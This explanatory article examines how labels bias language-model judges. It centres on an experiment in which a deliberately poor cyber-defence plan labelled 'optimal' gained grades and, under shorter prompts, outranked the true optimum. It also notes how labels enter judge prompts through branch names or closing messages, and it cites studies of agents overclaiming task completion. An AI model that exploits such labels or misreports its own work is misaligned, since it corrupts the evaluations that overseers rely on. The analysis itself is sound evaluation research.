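# Label effects on language-model judges: what happens when a weak strategy is called optimal

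## Language models as judges, and what a label is

Companies and researchers use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade plans, answers and the work of other models. The grade can depend on the label given to the work. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) found that calling a deliberately poor cyber-defence plan "optimal" raised its average grade from 1.76 to 3.44 on a six-point scale, although the plan had not changed.

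A judge is a language model that grades, ranks or passes work made by someone or something else. A label is wording attached to a piece of work that describes the work or its source but is not part of it. If a judge gives the same plan a higher grade when it is labeled "optimal", the difference shows that the label influenced the judge. That influence may or may not be an error, because a label can carry true information. Telling which requires an independent way of knowing the right verdict.

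### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work to be graded and C is everything else in the prompt, such as the grading criteria, a reference answer or some worked examples. The output ŷ is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference between two candidates or a written critique. The formula has no separate term for a label, so a label must be part of x or C, and the judge processes it as text along with everything else there.

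In the cyber-defence experiment, Malacaria and Zhang prompt the model to act as a cybersecurity expert. They give it an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take from an entry point to a target, and a list of the security controls that would hinder each step, with each control's cost and a high, medium or low rating for effectiveness. They then present the portfolios, each of which is a set of controls a defender buys within a budget. The model's task is to rank the portfolios by how much they reduce the intruder's chance of success along the most dangerous remaining path, and to grade each one.

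Language-model judges spread because they can apply written criteria to open-ended work thousands of times. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Older automatic measures, such as the BLEU score for translation, compare an output with a reference text, which helps little when a task has many good answers.

Some work cannot be graded from text alone. A written record of the steps taken by an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may look complete even though the database the agent was supposed to update is wrong. You et al. use the term Agent-as-a-Judge for evaluators that do their own checks before deciding, for example by running code, opening files or looking up a source.

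In 2026, language models act as judges at several stages of developing and selling AI systems, most visibly in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *Skill-Use* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow written rules, the judge gets one rule and a record of the agent's steps and must answer YES or NO, with a reason of at most 25 words. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8 to compare what an agent delivered with a measurement of which files it had read. The judge picks one of four categories, including "admission", for an agent that disclosed the gaps in its reading, and "omission", for one that did not disclose them but did not claim to have read everything.

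Outside leaderboards, developers use judges' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model trains towards whatever scores well, and to choose which machine-written examples enter a training set. Software teams use them to decide whether to release a new version of an agent, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes. If a label raised a grade used as a reward, the inflated grade would affect what the next model learns.

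### One item or several, words or numbers

Anyone who sets up a judge has to choose how many pieces of work it sees at once. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives simple templates for the two most common arrangements. In one, the judge sees a question and a single response and gives a score from 1 to 10. In the other, it sees two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. Malacaria and Zhang showed the judge eight portfolios side by side for each budget.

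Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, prefer pairs for most of their tests because they consider a judge scoring one answer without a reference easily influenced by context. A second answer gives the judge something to compare the first with, but Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found that labels changed verdicts in pairwise comparisons too. Malacaria and Zhang's grades are also partly relative, because their judges were told to use at least three or four different grades per budget. A label that raises one plan's grade could therefore lower the grade of an unlabelled plan in the same budget.

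The second choice is between words and numbers. In the main cyber-defence experiment, the judges picked from six verbal grades, running from "very bad" to "excellent", each with a short definition. Malacaria and Zhang then converted the grades to the numbers 1 to 6 to average them. When they asked for numbers directly, the plans' scores bunched together. Under a shorter description of the task, the deliberately poor plan averaged 2.17 and the mathematically optimal plan 4.59 with verbal grades, compared with 3.32 and 4.74 with numerical scores. Malacaria and Zhang take this as a reason to prefer categories. However, in the numerical version they also stopped requiring the judges to spread their scores, which could account for some or all of the bunching.

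A coarse format such as pass/fail can hide a label's effect, because the label may make a judge less sure of a pass without changing the verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Grounded but Not Immune*. To compare one wording with another, they switched from pass/fail to a count of the faults the judge reported.

### Three kinds of label

An evaluative label states how good the work is. Malacaria and Zhang attached one, "optimal defender", to the poor plan. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used another in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, where they put the comment "correct code" at the top of a program.

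A source label names who or what made the work. Marioriyad and colleagues added a line after each answer attributing it to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, without changing the answers themselves. The attributions were invented, so they gave the judge no true information about either answer.

A stated verdict is an earlier reviewer's conclusion, given to the judge. In Brown and colleagues' version, the judge is told that a domain expert has already reviewed the record of an agent's work and "determined with confidence that the agent left some of the task's requirements UNMET". An evaluative label, by contrast, is a claim about quality that isn't attributed to any reviewer or review. This verdict also relies on an expert's authority, but the expert only reviewed the work and had no part in making it.

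Real wording does not always sort itself so neatly. Moon and colleagues also inserted comments such as "I'm new to coding", which describe the author and only hint at the quality of the program. Code comments raise a second difficulty, because they sit inside the file that the judge has to grade. They still count as labels, since deleting them would leave the program running exactly as before. (Moon and colleagues stripped out all the original comments first, so that the inserted ones would be the only ones the judge saw.)

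Whether a statement counts as a label also depends on what the judge is asked. An agent's closing message, "all tests pass", is a label if the judge has to decide whether the code works. In the overclaiming study, the judge has to decide whether the agent told the truth about its own reading, so the closing message is part of the work being judged.

### How labels reach a prompt without anyone intending it

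Researchers add labels on purpose, but in ordinary use labels often come with the material being judged. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines two tools that use language models to review proposed changes to software. PR-Agent gives the model the contributor's title, branch name and description along with the code, so a contributor who names a branch "security-fix" labels the change as a repair, whether or not the code fixes anything. CodeRabbit passes on titles, descriptions and commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each saved change.

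File names and system names can enter the prompt in the same way. Suppose a script collects candidate plans from a folder and copies each file name into the prompt as a heading. If someone saved a plan as "optimal_plan_final", the judge receives an evaluative label that nobody decided to give it. If the headings come from a table of results, they may name the competing models. Malacaria and Zhang's names for the eight strategies included "Optimal" and "Poor defender", which would have posed this problem, but they replaced the names with neutral codes before any judge saw the plans.

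Reviewers' notes are a third route. Brown and colleagues point out that a deployed judge's prompt rarely contains only the task. It may also include a comment from a human reviewer, a flag from a cheaper model that did a first pass, or a list of criteria written with one particular failure in mind. People add these to be helpful, but they can still reveal which answer somebody expects.

The work being judged may also include a description of itself. A plan may open with the claim that it is comprehensive, and agents commonly finish with a message announcing success. Designers of judges differ over how to handle that message. Li describes showing it to the judge as common. The *Skill-Use* prompt lets the judge see the agent's final answer on request, but includes an instruction to disregard what the agent reports about its own intentions.

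Li tested whether the message matters by showing or withholding it at random while keeping the agent and the task the same. Contrary to expectation, judges who saw the message did not accept more failed work on average. This result averages over many tasks and covers only one kind of self-description, so it does not show that labels in general have no effect. It is still a reason not to assume that any label in a prompt must have changed the verdict.

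*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) shows that surface features of the work itself can mislead a judge, so removing labels may not fix the judge's errors. It covers agents that appear to have finished a task but have not. In one of its two test environments, the agents wrote no closing message, and the judges still failed to identify the false successes. They accepted long, complicated sequences of actions as finished work even when none of the actions had changed anything.

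### Measuring what a label does

Finding out whether a label changed a verdict requires knowing what verdict the judge would have given without it. The blind condition, which is the same evaluation with no informative label, provides this baseline. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses a judge prompt with a slot for a label beside each of two summaries, and hides the labels in the blind condition. Malacaria and Zhang needed a way to refer to eight plans, so they called them "defender_A" to "defender_H", which identifies each plan without making a claim about it.

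The label shift is the score of a piece of work with the label minus its score in the blind condition:

label shift = score(work, with label) − score(work, blind)

A positive shift means that the label raised the score. The shift is the difference between two scores for the same work, so measuring it doesn't require agreement on what score the work deserved. When a judge returns only pass or fail, the nearest equivalent is the share of verdicts that change.

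A one-point shift in score can be trivial or decisive, depending on the quality gap, which is the blind score of the better work minus that of the worse work. In the cyber-defence experiment, two of the eight strategies followed simple rules. One bought the most effective controls first, and the other bought the controls that applied to the most attack steps. Their blind averages were 3.55 and 3.91, a quality gap of 0.36. If a label added half a point to the lower score and left the other unchanged, the weaker strategy would rank above the stronger one.

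The quality gap depends on the judge's own blind grades, which can be wrong, so it may not reflect actual quality. Malacaria and Zhang's judges gave Claude's plans the lowest average grade of any language model's, even though those plans came closest to the optimum by the formal measure of risk. Blind grading removes the influence of the label but not the judge's other weaknesses.

Cue invariance is the standard that a judge unaffected by labels would meet. Tapwal and colleagues define it for the verdict in terms of probabilities, which in plain words come to:

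Pr(verdict | content, label) = Pr(verdict | content)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation requires that, for fixed content, adding, removing or swapping a label doesn't change the probability of any verdict. If a plan has a 70 per cent chance of being graded "bad" with no label, it must have the same chance when it is labelled optimal or poor.

The definition uses probabilities because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence. Ye and colleagues treat any change in verdict after they alter the prompt as a sign of bias, though they also rerun the unaltered prompt to see how often the verdict changes anyway. Brown and colleagues run each case three times with the stated verdict and three times without it, then compare the majority verdicts.

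A judge can be cue-invariant and still be useless, for example if it calls every plan "average". Tapwal and colleagues therefore call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. They apply it to a judge's stated reasons as well as its verdict. Any measurable property of the explanation, such as how far its wording leans towards the label, should on average stay the same when only the label changes. A judge fails this test if it grades a plan "good" with and without the label but praises its "optimal coverage" only when the label is present.

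## The experiment: a poor cyber defence relabelled as optimal

To show that a label made a verdict worse, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from a judge. Malacaria and Zhang got one from a planning problem with a mathematical answer, in which a defender with a limited budget must choose which security controls to buy. Given a model of how an attack could unfold, a solver can compute the best set of controls and a search can find a bad one.

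### Attack graphs and the risk of a portfolio

The model is an attack graph. *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Malacaria and colleagues, 2022) defines its nodes as the levels of access an intruder can hold, and its edges as the weaknesses that let the intruder gain more. Buczkowski and colleagues built one for a medium-sized utility company, starting from attack routes that industrial security engineers considered plausible. Security staff can't always test an industrial system directly, because even a routine test can set equipment moving. The paper mentions a network scan that caused a robotic arm to swing through 180 degrees.

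A control lowers the intruder's chance of getting through one or more edges. *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, measures a control's strength by its residual, the share of the intruder's chance that remains once the control is in place. A residual of 0.5 halves the chance, and a smaller residual means a stronger control. If two controls protect the same edge, their residuals multiply. Each control also has a direct cost in money and an indirect cost, such as disruption to normal work, and a portfolio of controls has to stay within a separate budget for each type of cost.

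An intruder has to succeed at every edge on a path, so the chance of completing the path is the product of the chances along it. The risk of a portfolio s is the chance on whichever path still suits the intruder best:

R(s) = max over all paths p of [ product of q(e, s) over every edge e on p ]

Here q(e, s) is the intruder's chance of success on edge e after the defender has bought s. The maximum reflects the pessimistic assumption that the intruder knows what the defender bought and takes the best path left. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other then responds. Of the portfolios the defender can afford, the optimal one has the lowest R(s).

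In an invented example, an intruder wants to reach a database by one of two paths. The first path is a single edge, which controls A (residual 0.1) and B (0.4) can both protect. The second has two edges; C (0.5) can protect the first and D (0.3) the second. The intruder always succeeds on an unprotected edge. Each control costs one unit, and the defender has a budget of two.

| Controls bought | Chance on the direct path | Chance on the two-step path | R |
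|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B and D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |

A and D are the best pair to buy. A and B make the direct path almost impassable, but the intruder takes the two-step path instead and succeeds every time. The table also shows that a stronger control can be no better than a weaker one. If the defender already has C, it makes no difference whether the second control is A or B, because the intruder's chance of success on the two-step path is 0.5 either way.

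Anyone grading these portfolios therefore has to trace the paths rather than just add up the strength of the controls. Buying the strongest controls first happens to give the right answer here, but if B's residual were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the same rule would pick A and B and leave the second path open. In one of Zhang and Malacaria's examples, the strongest of four controls never belongs in the best pair, because choosing it leaves a path undefended. In their simulations on random graphs with 50 nodes in five layers, portfolios chosen for strength alone left the intruder an average chance of success of 0.418, compared with 0.071 for portfolios from a standard optimisation.

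With four controls, a person can check all six pairs by hand. With 37 controls there are 2³⁷ combinations, about 137 billion, before the budget rules any out. Khouzani, Liu and Malacaria (2019), in *Scalable min-max multi-objective cyber-security optimisation over probabilistic attack graphs*, developed the solver that Malacaria and Zhang used to avoid this search. It takes logarithms, which turn the product along a path into a sum. It then gives each node a number V, which must be at least the logarithm of the intruder's best chance of reaching the target from that node. V is 0 at the target, and every edge e from a node i to a node j adds one condition:

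V(i) ≥ log q(e, s) + V(j)

The solver chooses the controls and the V numbers together, making V at the starting node as small as the conditions allow. That smallest value is the logarithm of R. In the invented example with A and D, the protected second step requires V ≥ log 0.3 at the middle node. The unprotected first step adds log 1, which is 0, so V must also be at least log 0.3 at the start. The direct edge sets a weaker condition there, V ≥ log 0.1. The smallest possible V at the start is therefore log 0.3, which gives R = 0.3, as in the table. This method combines the defender's choice and the intruder's reply into a single minimisation. Khouzani and colleagues report that solving it typically takes under four minutes for graphs of 20,000 nodes.

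### Seven graphs, eight portfolios and four judges

Malacaria and Zhang drew seven attack graphs based on well-documented kinds of attack, including ransomware, supply-chain compromise, abuse of cloud services, malware on shop payment terminals and intrusion into industrial control systems. The ransomware graph starts with initial access and includes later stages such as stealing credentials and moving across the network. An extra edge represents attackers who encrypt files without copying them out first. The graph's controls include multi-factor authentication at the entry point and backups near the end.

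Six of the graphs had four budgets, from tight to generous. The seventh was too small for a generous budget and had three, which makes 27 combinations of graph and budget. For each combination, Malacaria and Zhang prepared eight portfolios, or 216 in all. The solver produced one, and four language models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) produced one each. Two more came from the simple rules described earlier, which the paper calls Greedy (most effective controls first) and Coverage (most attack steps first).

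The eighth was the deliberately poor portfolio. Malacaria and Zhang searched every affordable combination of controls that used at least 80 per cent of the money budget, and selected one that left the intruder a high chance of success. Without the spending rule, the worst portfolio would be an empty one, which no competent judge should mistake for a good plan. Controls A and B in the invented example would pass the rule because they use the whole budget. One of them is the strongest control on offer, but the intruder still gets through every time.

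Four language models, all recent at the time, acted as judges: ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) came out on 17 November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) on 11 December, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, six months before Malacaria and Zhang published their results.

The prompt gave the judges the risk formula above and instructions to check whether each portfolio reduced the most dangerous paths or only protected isolated edges, and whether it left any important path uncovered. The definitions of the grades matter for the labels. "Excellent" meant "near-optimal; maximises security within budget", while "bad" meant "poor strategy; significant vulnerabilities unaddressed".

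Each judge gave one response per graph, covering every budget for that graph. A full run of the experiment therefore has 28 responses, with 108 grades for each type of portfolio (27 combinations times four judges). Besides the grades, each response included only one sentence of general insight, so the results show what the judges decided but little about why.

### What "optimal" means here

In the prompt, each control had two ratings of High, Medium or Low, one for its effectiveness and one for confidence in that estimate. Malacaria and Zhang converted each pair of ratings into a residual for the solver, from 0.1 for High effectiveness with High confidence to 0.9 for Low with Low. They did not show this conversion to the judges or to the language models that proposed portfolios.

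A judge could therefore notice an undefended path but couldn't calculate R. In the invented example, A would appear as High/High, B as Medium/High, C as Medium/Medium and D as High/Low. From these ratings, a judge could see that buying A and B leaves one path open, but not that B and D (R = 0.4) beat A and C (R = 0.5). That comparison depends on whether a High rating with low confidence counts for more than a Medium rating with medium confidence, which is a choice made in the conversion table.

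"Optimal" thus means optimal under the paper's model, with its graphs, its budgets and its conversion of ratings into numbers. Malacaria and Zhang say that the solver's answer is a reference point and not a validated real-world defence. When they let the effectiveness of each control in their example vary by up to 50 per cent, the best pair of controls changed in some scenarios. The contrast between a very good portfolio and a very bad one depends less on the numbers, since no conversion would make up for a purchase like A and B, which leaves a path with no control on it.

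### The blind grades

With neutral codes in place of names, the judges put the optimal portfolio first and the poor one last.

| Portfolio | Average grade (1 to 6) | Graded "excellent" | Graded "very bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4.82 | 43.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini | 4.63 | 33.3% | 2.8% |
| Grok | 4.56 | 37.0% | 2.8% |
| ChatGPT | 4.51 | 31.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude | 4.29 | 29.6% | 5.6% |
| Coverage | 3.91 | 24.1% | 3.7% |
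| Greedy | 3.55 | 15.7% | 10.2% |
| Poor | 1.76 | 0.9% | 59.3% |

The quality gap between the optimal and the poor portfolio is 3.06 points out of a possible 5. The judges called the poor portfolio "bad" or "very bad" in about 81 per cent of cases. They separated the top portfolios much less clearly, rating the optimal one only 0.19 points above Gemini's.

That lead also depended on the budget. It was clearest at the moderate level, where the optimal portfolio averaged 5.43 and the next best 4.82. With a generous budget, the optimal portfolio's average fell to 4.29, below Coverage and the portfolios from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Malacaria and Zhang suggest that with a generous budget, most sensible purchases give good protection, so there is little difference between them. The poor portfolio, however, did worst of all with a generous budget, averaging 1.21.

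Malacaria and Zhang also used a rank correlation to measure how closely the grades followed the formal risk. A value of −1 would mean that portfolios with higher risk always got lower grades, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was −0.87 on the first graph but only −0.27 on the seventh. Claude's portfolios were the most affected by this mismatch. The judges ranked them about where their risk would place them on the four simpler graphs, but more than two places too low on the three more complex ones. After looking through examples, Malacaria and Zhang concluded that Claude often chose controls that had weak individual ratings but together protected the right paths.

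Two further blind runs help to show what the judges relied on. In one, Malacaria and Zhang replaced familiar names such as "MFA" (multi-factor authentication) with codes such as "control_1" and left the graphs intact. The grades hardly changed, at 4.77 for the optimal portfolio and 1.82 for the poor one. In the other run, they removed the graphs as well. Greedy then rose to first place with 5.42, as one would expect if judges could see how strong each control was but not where it sat in the graphs. So the judges had been relying at least partly on the graphs. The poor portfolio still came last, with 2.36, which suggests that its weakness was partly visible from the ratings alone.

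### What the labels did

Malacaria and Zhang then repeated the evaluation under three conditions, adding an evaluative label to one portfolio each time. In the first, they labelled the optimal portfolio "optimal defender". In the second, they gave that label to the poor portfolio, while the true optimum appeared in the same prompt under a neutral code. In the third, they labelled the optimal portfolio as poor (the paper gives the wording as "poor strategy" in one place and "poor defender" in another). They left the rest of the prompt unchanged and used the earlier blind grades as the baseline. They tested source labels separately by swapping model names.

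| Portfolio and label | Blind average | Average with label | Mean shift | Median shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal portfolio, called optimal | 4.82 | 5.80 | +0.98 | +1 |
| Poor portfolio, called optimal | 1.76 | 3.44 | +1.68 | +1 |
| Optimal portfolio, called poor | 4.82 | 4.38 | −0.44 | 0 |

Adding two words that falsely labelled the poor portfolio "optimal" raised its grade from between "very bad" and "bad" to between "average" and "good". This increase was about three times as large as the 0.54 rise, from 1.82 to 2.36, that came from removing the graphs, which held the information the judges needed to find the portfolio's flaws.

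The increase was uneven. The median was +1, so at least half of the 108 grades rose by one point or less. The other half must have risen by at least 2.3 points on average to produce the mean of 1.68. In some cases, a judge that had graded the portfolio "very bad" graded it "average", "good" or better once it was labelled optimal.

Malacaria and Zhang describe the shift for the poor portfolio as the strongest of the three, and in raw points it is. But the optimal portfolio could not have gained as much. It started at 4.82 on a scale that ends at 6, so its gain of 0.98 was about 83 per cent of the 1.18 points available. The poor portfolio started at 1.76 and gained about 40 per cent of the 4.24 points available. By this measure, the label had a larger effect on the portfolio that really was optimal. Neither measure is clearly right, because both treat the step from "very bad" to "bad" as equal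 to the step from "very good" to "excellent". The raw figures alone don't show that judges are more easily swayed about bad work than about good work.

With the true label, the optimal portfolio averaged 5.80, close to a perfect score. That average requires about four in five of the grades to be "excellent", compared with 43.5 per cent in the blind condition. Under the paper's model, going along with the label made the grades more accurate, because the portfolio was the best one the budget allowed. The same tendency distorted the grades when a poor defence was labelled optimal.

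The judges evidently still considered the portfolio's contents as well as the label. The prompt defined "excellent" as near-optimal, so a judge that relied only on the label "optimal defender" would have given the poor portfolio a 6. The actual average was well below that, at 3.44.

The negative label had less effect on the judges than the positive one. The prompt used the phrase "poor strategy" to define "bad", which counts as 2 points, so if the judges had fully trusted the label, the optimal portfolio's grade would have fallen by 2.82 points, from 4.82 to 2. It fell by 0.44, about 16 per cent of that, and the median change of 0 means that at least half of the portfolio's grades did not fall at all. The scale's lower limit can't explain this small effect, because the grade could have fallen by 3.82 points before reaching it.

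### How close the poor portfolio came to winning

The false label closed a little over half of the 3.06-point quality gap, leaving the poor portfolio 1.38 points behind the optimal portfolio's blind average. Its new average of 3.44 would still have ranked last among the eight, just below Greedy's blind average of 3.55. Malacaria and Zhang also counted how often the relabelled portfolio got a strictly higher grade than the true optimum had received in the blind condition.

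| Judge | Poor portfolio, called optimal | Optimal portfolio, blind | Relabelled portfolio graded higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 4.41 | 33% |
| Claude | 3.37 | 4.82 | 26% |
| Gemini | 3.22 | 4.78 | 19% |
| Grok | 3.37 | 5.26 | 26% |
| All four | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |

Overall, the poor portfolio beat the optimum in 28 of the 108 comparisons (26 per cent). In the other 80 it tied or lost, and its average was lower with every judge. Under this prompt, the label usually failed to make the worst plan win. Being misled about one time in four would still be a serious problem for someone using a judge to choose a defence, especially as the blind grades had separated these two portfolios so widely.

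The label affected all four judges, and their average scores for the relabelled portfolio were fairly close, from 3.22 to 3.78. ChatGPT came closest to preferring the poor portfolio, with only 0.63 points between the two averages, partly because it had given the true optimum the lowest average of the four judges in the blind condition. Grok gave the optimum the highest average, 5.26, and had the widest gap between the two portfolios, but it still graded the relabelled one higher in seven of its 27 cases. The prompt for these results explicitly told the judges to assess risk reduction. Under two alternative prompts without that instruction, the relabelled portfolio won far more often.

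## When the label reverses the ranking, and what the experiment leaves open

Malacaria and Zhang repeated the blind grading and the false "optimal" label under two shorter prompts. In Experiment 2, they left out the risk formula and the instructions about the most dangerous paths, and asked the judges to analyse each portfolio's strengths and weaknesses, considering the effectiveness ratings, cost against protection, and coverage of attack paths. In Experiment 3, they kept this task but asked for numbers instead of the six verbal grades, and no longer required the judges to spread their scores. As in the main experiment (Experiment 1), a win means that the relabelled poor portfolio scored strictly higher than the true optimum did when graded blind.

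| Judge | Exp. 2: poor, called optimal | Exp. 2: optimal, blind | Exp. 2: wins | Exp. 3: poor, called optimal | Exp. 3: optimal, blind | Exp. 3: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.44 | 4.41 | 52% | 4.72 | 4.56 | 59% |
| Claude | 4.37 | 4.26 | 44% | 5.07 | 4.35 | 74% |
| Gemini | 4.59 | 4.85 | 37% | 5.83 | 4.82 | 82% |
| Grok | 4.19 | 4.85 | 37% | 5.56 | 5.21 | 67% |
| All four | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

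In Experiment 2 the relabelled portfolio averaged 0.19 points below the optimum overall, a difference that Malacaria and Zhang report is not statistically significant. ChatGPT and Claude gave the relabelled portfolio the higher average. The other 57 per cent of comparisons include ties, so the optimum did not win all of them. In Experiment 3 all four judges put the worst plan ahead. It averaged 5.30, while the highest blind average for any portfolio in that experiment was 4.81.

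### Label shift against quality gap

A false label reverses the average ranking when the label shift exceeds the quality gap. Under the shorter prompts, the label may have had a stronger effect, or the judges may have separated good plans from bad ones less clearly even without a label. The gaps and shifts below are calculated from the averages in Malacaria and Zhang's tables.

| | Poor, blind | Optimal, blind | Quality gap | Label shift | Shift ÷ gap |
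|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1.76 | 4.82 | 3.06 | 1.68 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 2 | 2.17 | 4.59 | 2.42 | 2.23 | 0.92 |
| Experiment 3 | 3.32 | 4.74 | 1.42 | 1.98 | 1.39 |

The ranking reversed mainly because the gap shrank. Between Experiments 1 and 3, the gap fell by 1.64 points, while the shift grew by 0.30. Even the largest of the three shifts, 2.23, would have left the poor portfolio behind in Experiment 1, and the smallest, 1.68, would have put it ahead in Experiment 3. The gap shrank almost entirely because the poor portfolio's blind average rose by 1.56 points; the optimum's fell by only 0.08.

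Removing risk reduction from the prompt increased the shift by 0.55 and reduced the gap by 0.64. Moving to numbers then reduced the shift by 0.25 and the gap by a full point. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a similar pattern in position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. In the experiments it describes, the size of that bias depended on how far the answers differed in quality.

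Malacaria and Zhang do not state the numerical scale of Experiment 3. All the averages are below 6 and resemble those from the verbal grades, which suggests a scale of 1 to 6 or a conversion to one. The reversal in the averages does not depend on the scale, because stretching a scale changes the shift and the gap in the same proportion. Comparisons with the other two experiments are less secure. If the scale were 0 to 10, the shift of 1.98 points would be 20 per cent of the range, compared with 34 per cent for the shift of 1.68 points in Experiment 1, so the label's effect would be weaker. The gap would also have shrunk by more than the table suggests.

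The scale could also affect the win rate. If the judges in Experiment 3 could use decimals or a wider range, fewer portfolios would tie, and some ties in Experiment 2 would become wins. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) handles such differences by having a model grade identical answers on thirteen numerical scales and converting every score to a range of 0 to 100. Nobody can make that conversion for Experiment 3 without knowing its scale.

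### Are numbers to blame?

The smaller gap in Experiment 3 could come from the numbers or from the missing instruction to spread the scores, and evidence from another task points to the missing instruction. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 15,406 answers in several formats. The models used the equivalent of 7 to 12 equally common levels on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 3 or 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. All three also picked the best answer slightly more often with the longer scale, although "best" meant the answer GPT-4 had rated highest. So numbers alone need not make a judge less discriminating. Malacaria and Zhang report no run that combined numbers with the instruction to spread the scores, which would have separated the two changes.

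Judges also respond to the numbers themselves, not only to the definitions attached to them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the grades while keeping each grade's definition, then converted the scores back. It compared how much each judge's scores changed with how much they changed when the judge repeated the task without renumbering. None of the judges tested was fully immune to the renumbering.

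A known tendency to avoid extreme scores explains only part of the change between Experiments 2 and 3. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models compressed their scores towards the middle of the scale. This should raise the lowest averages and lower the highest, but all eight blind averages rose. The three highest gained about 0.15 each, the two simple rules gained around 0.6, and the poor portfolio gained 1.15. If the two experiments used comparable scales, the judges became more lenient, especially towards weak plans.

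### Relying on what is easy to see

In Experiment 2, the judges were still told to consider coverage of attack paths, but they were no longer told that one badly protected path could ruin a plan. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a "criteria loophole", in which judges given a list of criteria overlook qualities that aren't on it. The change raised the average score across the four judges for Greedy, the rule that buys the most effective controls first, from 3.55 to 3.92. Malacaria and Zhang attribute this rise to ChatGPT and say the other three judges graded much as before. If so, ChatGPT's average for Greedy must have risen by about 1.5 points.

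A second example is the graph of an attack on shop payment terminals, where the judges in Experiment 3 consistently ranked Gemini's portfolio highest. That portfolio prioritised point-to-point encryption, which scrambles card data from the terminal onwards. Security professionals regard this encryption as a strong defence against this kind of theft, but in this graph it did not cover the attack paths as well as other purchases could. Malacaria and Zhang conclude that the judges favoured outside knowledge over the graph they were given.

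That may be reasonable judgement about real shops, where the control's reputation is useful evidence, but it was an error in the task set by the prompt. The error disappeared when the judges used verbal grades. In the main experiment, too, replacing familiar control names with codes had hardly changed the grades. The judges seem to have given more weight to reputation when the prompt contained less information, but this result comes from one graph, and Malacaria and Zhang report no numerical run with the control names hidden.

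Judges relied on visible ratings most clearly in the blind run without attack graphs, which Greedy won by more than a point. Its average score was 5.42, up from 3.77 when the judges had the graphs but not the control names. Coverage, the other simple rule, fell from 3.86 to 2.93, and the optimum fell from 4.77 to 4.31. Choosing the highest-rated controls is sensible without a graph, so the judges were arguably right to favour Greedy given the information they had. The gap between the optimal and poor portfolios shrank from 2.95 to 1.95 points. Nobody tested a false label in this condition, but a shift as large as the one in Experiment 1 would have closed most of the remaining gap.

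Harder graphs may have had a similar effect. From the first graph to the seventh, the correlations between formal risk and the judges' grades were −0.867, −0.581, −0.731, −0.558, −0.355, −0.315 and −0.266. Malacaria and Zhang class the last three graphs as more complex and interpret the weakening correlation as a sign that judges fall back on shallow rules when the structure gets complicated.

Part of the decline could come from calculating each graph's correlation across all its budgets together. Risk falls as the budget grows, but the judge was told to grade portfolios relative to others with the same budget. A portfolio with a large budget can therefore have low risk and still deserve a low grade, because others with the same budget have even lower risk. This would weaken the correlation even for a perfect judge, and more so on graphs where the budget makes a large difference to risk.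 The published p-values (the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance) are also hard to reconcile with the correlations. The strongest correlation, −0.867 from 96 observations, has a p-value of 3.49 × 10⁻⁴, while −0.355 from 128 observations has one of 8.50 × 10⁻⁹. With sample sizes this similar, the stronger correlation should have a much smaller p-value.

The judges' low ranking of Claude's portfolios on the three complex graphs supports Malacaria and Zhang's interpretation. If judges also rely on labels when they cannot work out the paths, the label shift should be larger on those graphs. The paper gives the shift only as an average over all seven graphs, so this prediction remains untested.

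### Praise, or just a name that stands out

The relabelled portfolio was the only one in its prompt with a distinctive name. The other seven had codes such as "defender_B", so the name "optimal defender" both stood out and implied high quality. Malacaria and Zhang did not test a prompt in which just one portfolio had a distinctive but neutral name, such as "blue defender", which would have shown how much of the shift came from the name standing out.

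Salience cannot be the whole explanation. The optimal portfolio also had a unique name when Malacaria and Zhang called it poor, and its grade fell by 0.44, so the meaning of the words mattered. A rough estimate is possible if a distinctive name adds s to any grade, and if praise adds the same amount v that blame takes away. For the optimal portfolio:

s + v = 0.98 and s − v = −0.44, so s = 0.27 and v = 0.71

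On these assumptions, salience would account for about a quarter of a point. Nothing in the data supports the assumption that praise and blame are equally strong, and the optimal portfolio's score had little room to rise, so the estimate only illustrates a possible size for the effect.

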